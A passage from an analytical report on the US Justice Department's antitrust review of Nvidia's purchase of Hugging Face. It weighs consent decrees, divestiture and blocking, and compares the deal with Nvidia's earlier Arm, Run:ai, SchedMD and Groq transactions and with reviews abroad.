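American law requires companies to notify the government of most large purchases and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Officials who want more evidence can issue a "second request", a demand for documents and data that often prolongs a review by many months. *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026) reported no public sign of a second request or a formal challenge by 29 October. The government does not normally announce second requests, so this was only weak evidence that none had been issued, and officials may have issued one since.

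A second request could show officials how Nvidia expected to recoup the purchase price, which outsiders can only guess at. Nvidia's managers presumably made forecasts before paying 86 times Hugging Face's revenue. If they counted on winning customers from AMD, officials would have good evidence that Nvidia had an incentive to favour its own chips. Nvidia's case would be stronger if the managers assumed only that more people would use open-weight models.

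The department could let the deal go through. Nvidia's promises would then remain voluntary, and AMD would have to rely on Nvidia's goodwill and the threat of users leaving. The department could still sue later if Nvidia used Hugging Face to exclude competitors, but it would have to show that harm had occurred or was likely, probably after years of investigation.

Officials could also allow the deal on conditions, usually through a consent decree, a settlement that a federal court approves and can enforce. A decree could make Nvidia's promises legally binding and add rules on ranking, routing and data. It would need the kind of detail in the table above, because a decree that only required Nvidia to "support" other chips would be nearly as hard to enforce as the original promise.

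Antitrust officials have often preferred to make a company sell part of a business, because a sale spares them years of supervising its behaviour. It is hard to see what Nvidia could sell without defeating the purpose of the purchase. Nvidia could transfer Transformers and llama.cpp to an independent foundation, as Meta did with PyTorch. AMD's engineers could then become maintainers and approve fixes without asking Nvidia. Nvidia would probably still employ most of the people who knew the code best, so its influence would fade only gradually.

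Finally, the department could ask a court to block the deal. Nvidia faced a similar challenge when it tried to buy Arm, a British company that licenses chip designs to much of the industry. When it announced that deal in 2020, Nvidia promised to keep Arm's licensing open and to remain neutral towards Arm's customers, many of which competed with Nvidia. The FTC still sued in December 2021, arguing that Nvidia could use Arm to weaken rivals and would gain access to their confidential information. Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

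The concerns about Hugging Face are very similar to those about Arm, but the government would have a harder case. Companies that had built products around Arm's designs would have needed years to replace them. Most open-weight models are free to copy, and AMD can maintain its own version of Transformers if it has to. The government would need to convince a judge that habit ties developers to the Hub strongly enough to harm competition between chipmakers.

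### What happened with Run:ai, SchedMD and Groq

Three earlier deals show how Nvidia and the authorities have behaved in comparable situations. The Justice Department has examined all of them.

Nvidia agreed in 2024 to buy Run:ai, which makes software that divides a company's GPUs among many users and jobs. The European Commission investigated whether Nvidia could use the purchase to disadvantage competing software and approved the deal without conditions that December. It found that Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre GPUs, but that Run:ai was not a major company in its market and customers had good alternatives.

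Run:ai's founders then promised to release its software as open source, so that it could eventually work with other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. In April 2025 Nvidia released the scheduler, the component that decides which job gets which GPU, but it continued to sell the full Run:ai platform commercially. Promises about openness leave a lot of room for disagreement. Nvidia could reasonably say that it had started to keep this one, but a rival could reasonably say that the most useful parts were still missing.

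The Run:ai decision is weak evidence about whether the Commission would approve the Hugging Face deal. Customers could switch from Run:ai to several similar products, but no other site outside China has nearly as many models or as large an audience as Hugging Face.

SchedMD is a closer comparison because rivals' customers already depended on its software. It develops Slurm, a free program that decides which jobs run on which machines in many of the world's supercomputers, including some with AMD chips. Nvidia bought the company in December 2025 and promised to keep Slurm open source and neutral between hardware vendors. Wallstreetcn reported that the purchase had made AI specialists worry about losing open access to Slurm, and that the Justice Department was reviewing the deal.

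The department has not announced any findings on SchedMD. Slurm's record of bug fixes and new features should show whether Nvidia has treated AMD users well, and would be better evidence about Hugging Face than any statement by Huang. But that record covers only one year, and Nvidia has known for much of it that officials were watching.

Groq was a competitor as well as a supplier of technology. In December 2025 Nvidia paid for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's designs and hired several of its executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. Reuters put the price at $17 billion, though others reported $20 billion. Groq continued to exist but had to raise money to rebuild around its remaining staff.

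Because Nvidia did not buy Groq, the deal did not go through an ordinary merger review. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Huang in March that Nvidia appeared to have structured the deal "to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators" (Warren's office, *Nvidia’s $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal*, 2026). The Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

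Nvidia defends the Groq deal as good for innovation and consumers. The Next Web pointed out that this defence does not explain why Nvidia chose a licence. It added that Nvidia had made a similar deal with the AI company Poolside, paying $6 billion for a licence and hiring 109 people.

Nvidia chose to buy Hugging Face outright, and officials can stop a purchase before it closes. That gives them more bargaining power than they had over the Groq deal, but they will lose much of it once this one closes. If they block the purchase, Nvidia might try to license Hugging Face's technology and hire its engineers instead. The Hub would stay independent, but Hugging Face could lose the people who maintain its libraries. That might be worse for AMD than a purchase approved with strong conditions.

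### Reviews outside the United States

As of early December, the European Commission, the British competition authority and China's regulator do not seem to have publicly opened reviews of the deal. France is conducting an antitrust investigation of Nvidia, but it concerns the company's wider conduct.

In September, Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) predicted that the deal would cause significant concern in the EU because of its size and its importance for European control over AI. But the Commission can normally review a deal only if the companies' sales are large enough. Even the lower of the EU's two sets of thresholds requires at least two of the companies to each sell more than €100 million a year within the EU. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million, so it would meet that test only if most of its sales were European.

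National authorities can refer some smaller deals to the Commission. Italy did so with Run:ai, and another country could do the same with Hugging Face. Britain's more flexible rules let its authority examine some purchases by companies with a large share of the British market, even if the target earns little there. No authority has opened a public review so far, perhaps only because the authorities are still deciding whether they have the power to do so.

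China also has a direct interest, because its laboratories use the Hub to reach foreign developers. Its regulator can examine deals below its usual thresholds. In 2020 it let Nvidia buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia continued to supply Chinese customers on fair terms. More than five years later, in September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law in connection with that deal. Politics may have influenced the announcement, which came during trade talks with the United States, which had restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China.
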